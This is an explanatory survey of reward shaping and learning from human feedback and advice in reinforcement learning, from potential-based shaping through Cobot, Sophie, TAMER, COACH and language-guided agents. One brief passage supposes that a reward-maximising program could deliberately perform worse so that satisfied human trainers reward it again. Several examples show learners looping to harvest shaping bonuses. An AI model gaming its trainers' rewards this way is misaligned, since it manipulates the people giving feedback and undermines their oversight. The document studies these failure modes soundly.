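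The −9 for reaching the goal takes back the credit that the rider received for getting close, and the rider still gains overall because of the 10. Leaving this term out is an error. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cites a 2017 result by Marek Grześ that a learner can settle on a different solution if final states keep a potential. Bahrpeyma also corrects the common statement that a loop earns no shaping reward. Two of the three moves in this loop earn a positive bonus, and a full lap from A comes to about −0.8. The theorem guarantees only that the rider can't raise its total by going round.

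Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If the designer knows nothing about how the task's states lead to one another, no other kind of bonus for moving between states is certain to be safe, although multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is also harmless. Someone who does know the task may be able to use a different bonus safely.

### How much a potential can help

The theorem guarantees that the extra reward won't change which policy is best, though learning may not be faster. That depends on the potential, and Klassen notes that an ideal potential would be the value function of the best policy.

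In the maze with ten forks, the best policy is worth about 0.39 at the first fork, 0.43 at the second and so on, and zero after a wrong turn. Using these values as potentials requires already knowing the way out. A correct first turn then earns 0.9 × 0.43 − 0.39, which is zero apart from rounding, while a wrong one immediately earns −0.39. A Q-learning robot that always takes the turn with the higher estimate, and flips a coin when they are equal, can make each of the ten possible mistakes only once. It therefore gets out by its eleventh attempt at the latest, compared with more than 500 on average for a robot that learns only from success and failure at the end.

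Rough knowledge can help too. Ng, Harada and Russell tested a grid on which every step gave a reward of −1 and a move went in the intended direction about 80 per cent of the time. They estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, and used this as the potential, so a square eight steps away had a potential of −10. The estimate ignores much of what can happen on the grid, but it sped up learning, and so did a potential half as large.

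Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that all this amounts to something simpler. Take two Q-learners. One receives the shaping bonus. The other receives no bonus, but its starting estimate for every action in state s is higher by Φ(s). Give them the same experience, and their errors on the first step are:

- With the bonus: R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)
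- With the raised starting values: R + γ max[Q(s′, b) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These expressions contain the same terms in a different order, so both learners make the same correction. The same argument applies to every later correction. Their estimates therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a given state. Any learner that chooses by comparing actions, as nearly all do, behaves identically in the two cases.

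For a learner that keeps a table of values, Wiewiora therefore advised filling in the table with the potentials and dropping the bonus. Sutton and Barto's textbook had already recommended putting this sort of knowledge in the initial value function, and potential-based shaping does this indirectly. Although the bonuses arrive throughout training, the teacher has in effect given all the advice before the first trial. Because the two methods are equivalent, poorly chosen potentials can slow learning just as starting values that are too low can, making a learner take exponentially long to find the goal.

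### Advice about particular actions

A potential on states can't express "turn left here", because it raises the starting value of left and right equally. In 2003 Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan extended the method by giving potentials to actions in states:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the learner's next action. This has an odd effect. Suppose that turning left at a junction is really worth 5 and turning right 4, and a teacher recommends left by giving it a potential of 2. If there is no advice about the next state, the learner receives a bonus of 0 − 2 = −2 for doing as it was told. Brys and Taylor, in *Speeding up a Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar case to show how a potential can discourage the very behaviour it was meant to encourage. The learned value of left comes to 5 − 2 = 3, and a learner that simply picks the higher value will go right.

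Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan added the potential back when the learner chooses an action. The totals are then 3 + 2 = 5 for left and 4 for right. At the start, when both learned values are zero, the totals are 2 and 0, so the learner tries left first. If the advice is wrong, the learned value of left falls until it offsets the potential, as it did with the keepaway players' fixed bonus. The guarantee still holds, but the learner now needs a special rule for choosing actions as well as an extra reward.

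In *Learning from Reinforcement and Advice Using Composite Reward Functions*, Papudesi and Huber (2003) had an adviser recommend places or moves to a robot finding its way around a map. Their program turned the recommendations into extra rewards, with limits to prevent loops. If the robot is at a point worth 10 and γ = 0.9, stepping away and coming back delays later rewards by two moves, which cuts that value to 8.1. A bonus for stepping away must therefore stay below 1.9, or the robot would shuttle back and forth forever.

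Within these limits, the advice could permanently change the robot's route, as Papudesi and Huber intended. An adviser may prefer a corridor for a reason that the task reward leaves out. Under potential-based shaping, such a preference has no lasting effect unless two routes are equally good. This keeps bad advice from doing lasting harm when the reward is right, but it also keeps the adviser from making up for a flawed reward.

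### The attempt to convert any advice

Setting potentials for actions is awkward even with the correct choosing rule. Harutyunyan and colleagues gave the example of an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the first state leads to the second, the bonus without discounting is 1 − 1 = 0, so the encouragement disappears. In 2015 they proposed letting the expert write down the bonuses they wanted and having the program work out suitable potentials.

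Harutyunyan and colleagues did this with a second value function, which learns from the expert's bonuses with their signs reversed. Call the desired bonus E. Once the second function has settled, it satisfies, on average,

Φ(s, a) = −E + γΦ(s′, a′)

and moving the terms around gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = E. The potential-based bonus is then the one the expert asked for.

They tested it on a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner and a bonus for every move right or down. When they added this bonus directly, the learner found a loop and got worse with practice. The converted version learned faster than a learner without advice. In a pole-balancing task with a limit of 10,000 steps, it averaged 9,982 steps by the end of training, compared with 5,115 for the unaided learner. (They tuned the discount factor separately for each method. With the same one for both, the figures were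 8,662 and 5,115.)

They also claimed that if all the potentials started at zero, the learner could choose actions in the ordinary way and still find the best policy. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that this was wrong. The sum still subtracts the potential at the time of each choice. Starting the potentials at zero removes that term only from the first choice, because the second value function changes afterwards. In the junction example, suppose the expert wrongly recommends right and its learned potential is −2. Subtracting −2 raises the value of right from 4 to 6, which beats 5 for left, and more practice doesn't correct the error. In 2012 Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko had shown that potentials may change during learning, but their potentials depended only on the state, so the leftover term was the same for every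 action.

Harutyunyan and colleagues had tested their 2015 method only with good advice. Behboudian and colleagues tested it on a grid of four squares, with an expert who rewarded the learner for moving away from the goal. Over 50 runs, an unaided learner found the shortest route, but a learner using the 2015 method did not, even with more exploration.

Adding the current potential back when choosing actions restored the best policy. To the researchers' surprise, it also made good advice slow learning. The potentials of recommended actions keep falling as the second function learns, so the correction subtracts more than the earlier bonuses added.

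Their alternative doesn't change the reward. The program learns one set of values from the task and another from the advice. It combines them only when it chooses an action, and the weight on the advice fades to zero. This worked with both good and bad advice. But they set the weight to fade over 50 episodes for the good expert and 5 for the bad one, and a learner couldn't have known which to use. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) raises the same problem, that a fixed schedule wastes effort on bad advice and may drop good advice too soon.

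### What conversion gains and loses

Converting advice into extra reward through potentials on states takes one line of arithmetic and works with existing learning algorithms. Mistaken advice can waste the learner's time, but it doesn't change which policy is best. It is harder to judge from published results how much time shaping saves. Brys and Taylor point out that most papers involved a lot of tuning beforehand, both of what knowledge to include and of how large to make the bonus. Since shaping is meant to reduce the number of trials needed, the trials spent on tuning should be counted too.

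The drawback is that everything the teacher knows has to become a number. Suppose a teacher says "turn left, because the bridge on the right is closed", and the program converts this into a bonus of 2 for left. The learner's values don't refer to the bridge, so when it reopens, the learner has to discover the change by going right again. Rewards can capture conditions somewhat better than reasons, since a designer can write a bonus that applies only when an enemy is near. But the learner sees only the amounts it receives, whereas Maclin and Shavlik's network stored the condition itself and could learn an exception to it.

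Extra reward represents corrections even less well. In Papudesi and Huber's scheme, recommending one of four actions adds 3 to that action's score and takes 1 from each of the others. If the adviser recommends each action once, every score returns to zero. Papudesi and Huber reasoned that such an adviser probably doesn't know which action is best. But the scores would be the same if the adviser had changed their mind three times and been right at the end.

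## What people do with a reward button, 2001 to 2017

Designers wrote most of the shaping rewards of the 1990s before training began. A person watching the learner can instead supply rewards during training, by pressing one button for "good" and another for "bad". This takes no programming, so anyone who can tell good behaviour from bad could teach a machine. Most early systems passed the person's signals to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm as if they came from the environment. That assumes people's button presses follow the same pattern as a reward function's output, and around 2000 researchers began studying whether they do.

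### Cobot in the Living Room

*A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) described Cobot, a program in the text-only online community LambdaMOO. Members moved between the rooms of an imaginary mansion, where they chatted and typed verbs to hug, comfort or spank one another. Cobot spent most of its time in the mansion's Living Room, and every few minutes it chose one of nine actions. It could say nothing, raise a topic (in four ways), start a word game called a roll call (in two ways), comment on the room's mood or introduce two people. Members could type "reward" or "punish" in response. A hug counted as a weaker reward and a spank as a weaker punishment.

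Isbell and colleagues had Cobot learn a separate policy from each member and mix the policies of whoever was in the room. This let Cobot adapt to different tastes and kept a few keen trainers from deciding how it behaved towards everyone.

Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received feedback 3,171 times, from 254 people. Most soon lost interest, with 218 giving feedback 20 times or fewer, and for most members Cobot's policy stayed close to random choice. But one member, "User M", gave feedback 594 times and clearly liked roll calls. The policy Cobot learned for M chose a roll call 99 per cent of the time, against 22 per cent for random choice, and Cobot's behaviour shifted strongly towards roll calls whenever M came in.

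Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, so the experiment still looked like a failure by the field's standard measure. Isbell and colleagues argued that average reward was the wrong measure. M and another dedicated trainer both gave less feedback over time, although Cobot had learned what they liked. Satisfied people saw no need to keep rewarding it. Tastes also changed, since a joke that amuses people at first may irritate them months later.

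An automatic reward function gives as much reward for the thousandth success as for the first. If people stop giving rewards once they are satisfied, a program that maximises total reward can collect more by doing worse now and then, so that people reward it for improving again.

### Teaching Sophie to bake a cake

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, looked more closely at what people meant by their rewards. They had 18 people play a video game in which a simulated robot, Sophie, had to learn to bake a cake. The kitchen contained flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray, and Sophie could turn, pick things up, put them down and use one thing on another. One way of making the cake took 28 actions. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt with a reward of −1.

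The players could not give Sophie orders, but at any moment they could drag the mouse up to send a positive message or down to send a negative one, with a value between −1 and 1. They could also click on an object to show what the message was about. The program recorded these clicks for the researchers, but Sophie's Q-learning algorithm treated every message as an ordinary reward. Players earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone at the end. All but one taught her the task.

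The instructions described the messages as feedback, yet many players used them to tell Sophie what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 players rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf. Sophie had not yet done anything useful with it, so the researchers interpreted the reward as "pick this up". In interviews, many players confirmed that they had clicked on objects to show Sophie which one to use.

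This causes errors in Q-learning, which credits a reward to the action just taken. Suppose Sophie turns to face the shelf and the player gives the bowl a reward of 1, meaning that Sophie should pick it up next. If all estimates are zero and the step size is 0.3, the value used in the study, the program raises its estimate for turning towards the shelf to 0.3 and leaves its estimate for picking up the bowl at zero. The program now favours the turn instead of the action the player wanted to encourage.

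Players also gave mostly positive rewards, 69.8 per cent on average. Most gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was doing badly, so its later improvement can't be the only reason. Some said they believed Sophie would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues suggested that players might be encouraging Sophie as they would a person, or might have given up on negative rewards because it didn't visibly react to them.

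Unlike Cobot's trainers, the players gave more feedback over time. Their rate rose during the first three quarters of the session and averaged 0.77 rewards per action overall. Several said they rewarded Sophie more because they had noticed it learning. Many also stopped clicking on particular objects once they saw that it made no difference. The amount of feedback may have differed between the two studies because the kitchen players were paid at the end of a single session, while Cobot's trainers were unpaid and could leave at any time.

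### A separate way to point

Thomaz and Breazeal then gave players a second kind of message. With the right mouse button, a player could put a yellow square on an object, meaning "pay attention to this". Sophie waited 1.5 seconds before each action. If a square appeared, Sophie chose at random among the actions involving that object. The left button still sent rewards, which the program used as before.

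They recruited new players for this version and compared them with people who could only send rewards, 28 players in all.

| Average per player | Rewards only | Rewards and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed to learn the task | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions needed | 816 | 368 |
| Attempts ending in failure | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Different states visited | 124 | 63 |

Guidance roughly halved the training Sophie needed. The square gave her new information, and it also gave players somewhere to put messages that would otherwise have contaminated the rewards. Either could explain the gain. In a smaller test that helps separate the two, one of the researchers trained Sophie on a simplified task, ten times with guidance and ten times without, and always rewarded the action just taken, which is how the algorithm is meant to be used. Guidance still cut the number of actions needed by 39 per cent. The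 extra information therefore helps even when the teacher never misuses the reward, but a test with one expert on an easier task can't show how much of the ordinary players' gain came from each source.

People also seemed to use negative rewards to mean more than "do this less often". Thomaz and Breazeal had Sophie respond to a clearly negative reward by undoing its last action where possible, for example by putting down what it had just picked up. In an online experiment with 97 people, this cut the average number of failed attempts from 6.9 to 4.4. The number of actions fell by 12 per cent, but this was not quite statistically significant.

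In another online version, Sophie looked at each object it was considering before it acted, so players could see when it was undecided. They gave more of their guidance when it had many options and less when it had few. A further version added a separate button for encouragement, which made players less likely to use the ordinary reward to encourage Sophie.

### TAMER: predicting the trainer

An alternative to giving people more buttons is to keep the single signal and change how the program interprets it. Knox and Stone (2009) did this in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* with a system called TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement.

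They started from what an attentive person does when judging an action. In the game Tetris, falling pieces pile up and a complete row disappears. A good player may approve of a placement that completes no row because it leaves room for later pieces. The trainer has already thought about the consequences, so the program has no need to work them out by adding up future signals. For each possible action, TAMER predicts the signal the trainer would give, and then chooses the action with the highest prediction. After a signal it corrects the prediction:

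error = signal received − signal predicted

This is supervised learning, with the trainer's signals as the labels. The program makes no correction when the trainer sends nothing, because the trainer may be distracted or have finished.

Adding up human signals can do real harm. Suppose a robot is one step from its goal, where training ends. The trainer gives 1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back. Reaching the goal earns 1. With γ = 0.9, stepping back and forward again earns −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4, and the robot can repeat this every two moves. Its return is

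0.4 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.1

A learner that maximises the return will therefore go back and forth forever, like the simulated bicycle that circled for its bonus. TAMER instead compares 1 with −0.5 and steps forward. The trainer's mild criticism made sense as a judgement of one step, but not as an amount to weigh against later praise. According to the 2020 survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, Knox and Stone later compared discount factors for human signals and found that zero worked better.

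TAMER also has to allow for reaction time. In Mountain Car, a task in which a simulated car rocks back and forth to get up a steep hill, the program acts about every 0.15 seconds, too fast for anyone to judge each action separately. Knox and Stone assumed that a signal referred to a moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that range equally likely. For a signal that arrives just as an action ends, the credit is:

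| Action took place | Part inside the range | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds ago | None | 0% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds ago | 0.10 seconds | 25% |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds ago | 0.15 seconds | 37.5% |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds ago | 0.15 seconds | 37.5% |

Nine people used two keys to train TAMER to play Tetris. Knox and Stone compared the results with published figures for programs that learned from the game's score.

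| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Best lines per game | Games needed for the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| A value-learning program | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | About 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Policy search (cross-entropy method) | About 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | About 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER learned far faster than the others but then stopped improving, and the best of them ended up nearly 9,000 times better. Most trainers gave no more feedback after the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve its play. The count of three games also leaves out the two other copies each trainer had already trained for practice.

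In Mountain Car, with 19 trainers, the advantage was smaller. TAMER did better than a well-tuned Sarsa learner for the first five attempts and about the same after that. Cars trained by the five best trainers beat Sarsa throughout, while those trained by the five worst did somewhat worse. Knox and Stone concluded that human signals were most useful early on and suggested using the task's own reward for fine-tuning later.

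### Policy shaping: approval as evidence

TAMER uses the size of the signal, so it distinguishes an approval of 1 from one of 0.5. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) proposed a method that uses only whether the signal is positive or negative. The method treats an approval as evidence that the action is the right one in that state, and assumes that the person giving it is sometimes mistaken.

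Let C be the probability that any one signal is correct, and let Δ be the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals for an action in a state. The probability that the action is right is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Suppose signals are correct 80 per cent of the time and an action has two net approvals. If the action is right, the chance of two approvals is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If it is wrong, both approvals are mistakes, and the chance is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, the probability that it is right is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94 per cent.

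Three approvals and one disapproval give the same result, because each disapproval cancels one approval. Two more disapprovals than approvals give 6 per cent. If a teacher presses at random, C is 0.5 and the result is always 50 per cent, so the program ignores the teacher.

The program can combine the probabilities it gets from feedback with those it learns from ordinary reward by multiplying them and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose it can turn left or right. Feedback gives left a probability of 94 per cent, and the policy learned from reward gives it 30 per cent. The scores are 0.94 × 0.3 = 0.28 for left and 0.06 × 0.7 = 0.04 for right, so the program goes left 87 per cent of the time. If further experience reduces the reward-based figure to 2 per cent, the combined figure drops to about 25 per cent. Experience can therefore outweigh the teacher's feedback, whereas earlier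 methods needed someone to set a schedule for the advice to fade.

The formula requires an estimate of C and assumes that the teacher's mistakes are independent. A teacher who has misunderstood the task makes the same mistake every time, and each repetition increases the program's confidence in the wrong answer. Griffith and colleagues' method outperformed three ways of using feedback as a number, but they tested it with a simulated teacher whose mistakes were random.

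### COACH: better or worse than usual

Neither method allows for a trainer whose standards change. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers expect more as the learner improves, but had not tested it. In 2017 James MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people online to give feedback to a simulated dog. Everyone saw the same final performance, but some had first seen worse performances and others had seen equally good or better ones. People gave more favourable feedback when the dog had been improving, so their feedback depended on the learner's current policy as well as on the action.

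MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that such signals resemble an *advantage*, the value of an action minus the average value of what the learner currently does in that state. Suppose a robot can turn left, go straight on or turn right, worth 10, 6 and 2. A poor robot turns right 80 per cent of the time and makes each of the other choices 10 per cent of the time. Its average is

0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.2

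For a good robot, which turns left 80 per cent of the time, the average is 8.8.

| Action | Value | Advantage for the poor robot | Advantage for the good robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | +6.8 | +1.2 |
| Straight on | 6 | +2.8 | −2.8 |
| Right | 2 | −1.2 | −6.8 |

A trainer should praise the poor robot for going straight on but criticise the good robot for it. An ordinary reward for that move would be the same for both. A TAMER learner that improved from the first column to the second would receive contradictory labels for going straight on and would have to unlearn the earlier ones. The table also fits the behaviour of Cobot's trainers. Once a robot always turns left, turning left is exactly as good as its usual behaviour, so the advantage is zero and the trainer has no feedback to give.

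An algorithm for using advantages already existed, because the temporal-difference error that trained the pole-balancing actor equals the advantage on average if the critic's values are accurate. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), puts the trainer in the critic's place:

change in policy = α × signal × (direction that makes the last action more likely)

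They used it to teach several behaviours to a physical robot that relied on noisy camera images.

Under the advantage reading, the poor robot in the table should receive negative signals for most of what it does, but the kitchen players mostly praised Sophie from the start. People seem to mix encouragement with their judgements, and COACH can't separate the two.

### The same signals under four readings

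Suppose a person is training a robot at a single junction. They reward two left turns with 1 each and one right turn with 0.4. The robot then turns left twice more, and the satisfied trainer does nothing. All estimates start at zero and the step size is 0.5.

| How the program reads a signal | After three signals | After two left turns without a signal |
|---|---|---|
| As a reward | Left 0.75, right 0.20 | Left 0.19, right 0.20; the robot switches to right |
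| As a judgement of long-run worth (TAMER) | Left 0.75, right 0.20 | No change |
| As evidence, correct 80% of the time (policy shaping) | Left 94%, right 80% | No change |
| As a comparison with usual behaviour (COACH) | Left more likely than right | No change |

The first program treats silence as a reward of zero, so it stops the behaviour that satisfied the trainer. The other three continue it, for different reasons, and would behave differently from one another in other situations. The number doesn't determine what the learner should do until somebody decides what people mean by it.

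The experiments are better evidence against the first reading than for any one of the others. They involved small groups, mostly working on simple simulated tasks, and the kitchen players rated their experience of machine learning above average. The interface also affected the results, since players could reward an empty bowl only because the game let them attach a reward to an object. The same players judged, pointed and encouraged within one session, so there may be no single correct reading.

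*Reinforcement learning with human advice* distinguishes feedback on past actions from guidance about future ones. Feedback can be *evaluative*, like all the signals in the table, or *corrective*, also showing what the learner should have done. (Some researchers asked people which of two attempts was better, a method that developers later used for language models.) The survey found that evaluative feedback is usually the easiest to build, because a signal with two values works for almost any task. Corrections and guidance spare the learner some trial and error but need more preparation. Before a player could point Sophie to the bowl, a programmer had to define what a bowl was and which actions involved it.

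## Instructions, manuals and comments in learning, 2009 to 2021

The 2004 robot soccer project trained its translator on 500 English sentences, each paired with a formal version. From 2009, researchers showed that programs could learn to interpret language partly from reward. If a program acts on its reading of a sentence and gets a bad result, it has probably misread the sentence.

Over the next decade, researchers used text to give agents tasks, background information, advice, rewards and feedback.

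### Following Microsoft's instructions

In *Reinforcement Learning for Mapping Instructions to Actions*, Branavan, Chen and colleagues (2009) trained a program to carry out articles from Microsoft's help website on a Windows 2000 computer. At each step, the program picked some words from the article, a command such as a left click, and an object on the screen. An article took about ten actions on average, and the program had about 27 to choose from at each step.

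Checking automatically whether the computer problem was fixed would have been hard, so as a rough substitute the researchers checked whether any word in the next sentence matched something on the screen. For example, if the next sentence contains "Run" and the screen shows an item called "Run...", the program has probably carried out the previous sentence correctly. If no word matched, the program received −1. Otherwise it received a positive reward, which was higher if it had used more of the words and taken fewer actions.

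The program gave a weight to each feature of a possible action, such as pairing the word "select" with a left click. Suppose four actions are equally likely and only one has this feature. If the program picks that action and receives a reward of 1, it raises the weight by 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the chance of picking the action rises from 25 to 41 per cent. If the reward is −1 instead, the chance falls from 25 to 14 per cent.

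The researchers also tried the method on tutorials for a puzzle game, where the reward depended on whether the program could still clear the grid. They compared it with training on action sequences that people had written out.

| Training signal | Windows actions correct | Windows articles fully correct | Puzzle tutorials correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 64.7% | 37.5% | 45.3% |
| Reward, plus written-out actions for about a quarter of the texts | 72.3% | 47.5% | 52.3% |
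| Written-out actions for every text | 75.6% | 52.5% | 63.0% |

The program therefore learned a good deal about what the instructions meant from reward alone. The puzzle result should be interpreted with some care, though, because a version that couldn't see the tutorials still solved 34 per cent of the puzzles.

### Reading the manual for Civilization II

A game manual gives general advice rather than the step-by-step instructions of a help article, and much of that advice is irrelevant at any given moment. In *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*, Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2014) gave a program the official manual of Civilization II, a strategy game in which players build cities, develop technologies and fight for control of a map. One of the manual's 2,083 sentences recommends building cities on plains or grassland with a river. A program without the manual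 would have to build cities in many bad places to learn this.

The program chose each move by *Monte-Carlo search*, which means playing many simulated games from the current position. For each possible action in a simulated game, it went through these steps:

1. It picked the sentence in the manual that seemed most relevant to the position and the action.
2. It labelled each word in the sentence as describing an action, describing a situation, or neither.
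3. It estimated the action's value from features of the game and the labelled words. One such feature was present when the action was to irrigate and the sentence had "irrigate" as an action word.

After 20 steps of each simulated game, the program divided its own score by its opponent's and compared the result with its estimate. It then adjusted the weights of the single four-layer neural network that chose the sentence, assigned the labels and estimated the value. After 500 simulated games, it played the action with the best average result. Nobody had told it which sentences mattered or what they meant. It also started learning from scratch before every move, so in a game of 100 steps it had to learn the meaning of "river" up to 100 times.

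The opponent was the game's built-in computer player.

| Player | Games won within 100 steps | Full games won |
|---|---|---|
| Simple linear model, no text | 17.3% | 24.8% |
| Neural network, no text | 26.1% | 31.5% |
| Full model with a scrambled manual | 40.3% | Not tested |
| Full model without word labels | 46.7% | Not tested |
| Full model | 53.7% | 65.4% |

(The first published results, from 2011, gave higher figures for full games. A bug had been crashing the game, more often when the program was losing.)

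The scrambled manual contained the same words in random order. A program using it had a network as large as the full model's but no usable advice, and it still won 40.3 per cent of games. The full model beat the network without text by 27.6 percentage points, so only 13.4 of those points came from the meaning of the sentences. The larger network probably accounts for much of the rest, and single words that matched names in the game may also have helped.

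The manual was most useful early on. When the researchers took it away after 50 steps, the program won 53.3 per cent of games, almost the same as with the manual throughout. They pointed out that the manual is for beginners and covers little of later play.

FOO, the Hearts program, had used logic to derive a playable rule from a piece of advice. The Civilization player instead learned which words tended to go with good moves, without working out what a sentence implied. This was much less precise, but it needed no hand-written definitions.

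### Explaining Mario out loud

In *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017) asked five people to explain how to play Mario Bros. to someone who knew nothing about it. They talked about objects and said things like "jump on enemies". Nobody mentioned a distance or a speed, whereas the soccer players' rules had needed conditions such as "within 8 metres".

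The researchers wanted to separate advice about what to do from warnings about what to avoid. They used a *sentiment analysis* program, which classifies text as positive or negative and had been trained on film reviews. It did badly at first because harmless advice about Mario often mentions enemies, shooting and holes. It classified "There are holes in the ground you should jump over" as negative, which would have turned advice to jump into a warning against jumping.

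Krening and colleagues therefore split each negative sentence into clauses and treated it as advice if at least half of them were positive or neutral. For example, "there are holes in the ground" is negative and "you should jump over" is neutral, so a sentence with these two clauses counts as advice. This raised accuracy from 56 to 83 per cent for free explanations and from 50 to 86 per cent for explanations that followed a suggested format.

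The suggested format, "When Mario encounters an object, he should do this action", made people's advice worse. Almost everyone recommended jumping for almost every object, but a Mario who only jumps on the spot never finishes the level. Krening and colleagues thought people were concentrating so hard on the format that they had little attention left for the content.

The learner followed each piece of advice a set number of times for each position of the object, for example the first 25 times it saw a coin up and to the right. After that it relied on the values it had learned from reward. With the best participant's advice, Mario fell into about 16 per cent of chasms after 400 rounds of training, compared with 34 per cent with no advice or deliberately bad advice. The learner recovered quickly from bad advice, but mediocre advice could be harder to unlearn, because following it earned some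 reward and the learner was slow to find anything better.

These learners got their advice from a form on which people matched listed objects with listed actions. The experiment therefore tested the sentiment filter and the learner separately, and never trained a learner on what people had said aloud. Many participants had also given reasons for their advice, such as jumping on an enemy to avoid losing a life. The learner could not use these reasons, and they often caused errors in the filter because they mentioned something bad.

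In *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019), 24 people trained two learners to rescue an injured person from a radiation leak in a simulated building. One learner took spoken praise and criticism and used policy shaping, which treats approval as evidence that an action was right. The other took the words "up", "down", "left" and "right". It followed each instruction at once and kept moving in that direction for several steps, so in a simulated test "down" and "right" were enough to guide it through a ten-step rescue.

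People gave the two learners similar numbers of instructions, but the learner that took directions earned more reward and needed less training time. People also found it less frustrating and more intelligent. This fits the idea that saying what to do conveys more than saying how well it went. But the learners also differed in how quickly they responded and how long each word had an effect, so the experiment can't show how much the content of the words mattered. Directions always overrode what the learner had learned from reward, and the learner kept following a wrong one until the person corrected it.

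### Turning a sentence into a reward

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders, cross platforms and avoid a skull before earning any points. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that a standard learner still scored zero after more than 200 million frames. In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Goyal, Niekum and Mooney tried to help by rewarding a learner when its actions matched those described in a sentence.

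Online workers watched three-second clips of people playing the game and wrote what they would tell a friend to do to play like that. This produced 6,870 usable descriptions, such as "go left jumping once". A neural network then learned to predict whether a description matched a stretch of play. Its input for the play was the share of time spent on each action, for example 60 per cent moving left and 20 per cent jumping, without any images of the screen.

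While the learner practised, the network estimated the probability that its actions so far matched the instruction. The researchers subtracted the probability that the actions didn't match and used the result as the potential in Ng, Harada and Russell's shaping bonus.

Suppose the instruction is to go left and the estimated probability of a match rises from 0.6 to 0.7 after a step to the left. The potential rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and with γ = 0.99 the bonus is about 0.2. If the learner then goes right and the probability falls back to 0.6, the bonus is about −0.2. A bad match between sentence and actions can therefore slow learning, but it doesn't change which policy is best.

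Goyal and colleagues tested this on 15 short tasks. Each had a fixed starting point and a fixed goal, and reaching the goal earned a reward of 1. After 500,000 steps, learners with instructions had reached the goal 1,529 times on average, 69 per cent more than the 903 times for learners without them, although the figure in the abstract is 60 per cent. Learners with instructions needed 28 per cent fewer steps to reach 903 successes. They learned significantly faster on 11 tasks and significantly more slowly on one.

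The instructions for the task that went badly included "Jump once then down". The network hardly connected this sentence with jumping, and tended to give higher scores for moving left. The researchers suspected this was because people use the same word for jumping on the spot, to the left and to the right. Since the network received only totals, it also couldn't distinguish "jump, then go down" from "go down, then jump", or use "go towards the ladder". Cao, Ramachandra and Yu (2023), in *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method and averaged more successes on 15 tasks from the same game.

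### Predicting the teacher's reply

Goyal and colleagues reduced each sentence to a number before the learner received it. In *Dialog-based Language Learning*, Weston (2016) had a program learn from the words themselves. The program read short stories and answered questions about them. If a story says that Mary travelled to the kitchen, and the program answers "bedroom" when asked "Where is Mary?", the teacher might reply "No, the answer is kitchen".

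Weston trained a neural network to predict this reply. The network read the story and the question, and gave each possible answer a probability. It was then given the answer the teacher had heard, and predicted the teacher's reply. If "kitchen" had a high probability and the answer was "bedroom", the network should predict a correction. When it predicted the wrong reply, training also adjusted the part that assigned probabilities to the answers. After training, Weston removed the layers that predicted replies, which left a network that answered questions.

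The comparison program copied only the answers that had earned a reward. In the results below, only 10 per cent of the answers in the training data were correct. The film questions came from a much larger set.

| Teacher's reply to a wrong answer | Stories: copying rewarded answers | Stories: predicting replies | Films: copying rewarded answers | Films: predicting replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 92% | 54% | 32% | 34% |
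| "No", with a hint | 91% | 99% | 32% | 58% |
| "No", with a supporting fact | 96% | 99% | 32% | 44% |
| "No", with the right answer | 96% | 96% | 32% | 57% |
| "No", with the right answer, and no rewards at all | 22% | 98% | 21% | 53% |

The last row is the most surprising, because the program learned to answer correctly with no reward and without being told that "yes" is better than "no". Weston's explanation is that a program can't predict whether the teacher will say "yes" or "no" unless it knows the right answer, so it learns the answer as a by-product of predicting the reply. Combining copying and prediction worked best overall, averaging 60 per cent on films across ten kinds of supervision, compared with 38 for copying alone and 45 for prediction alone.

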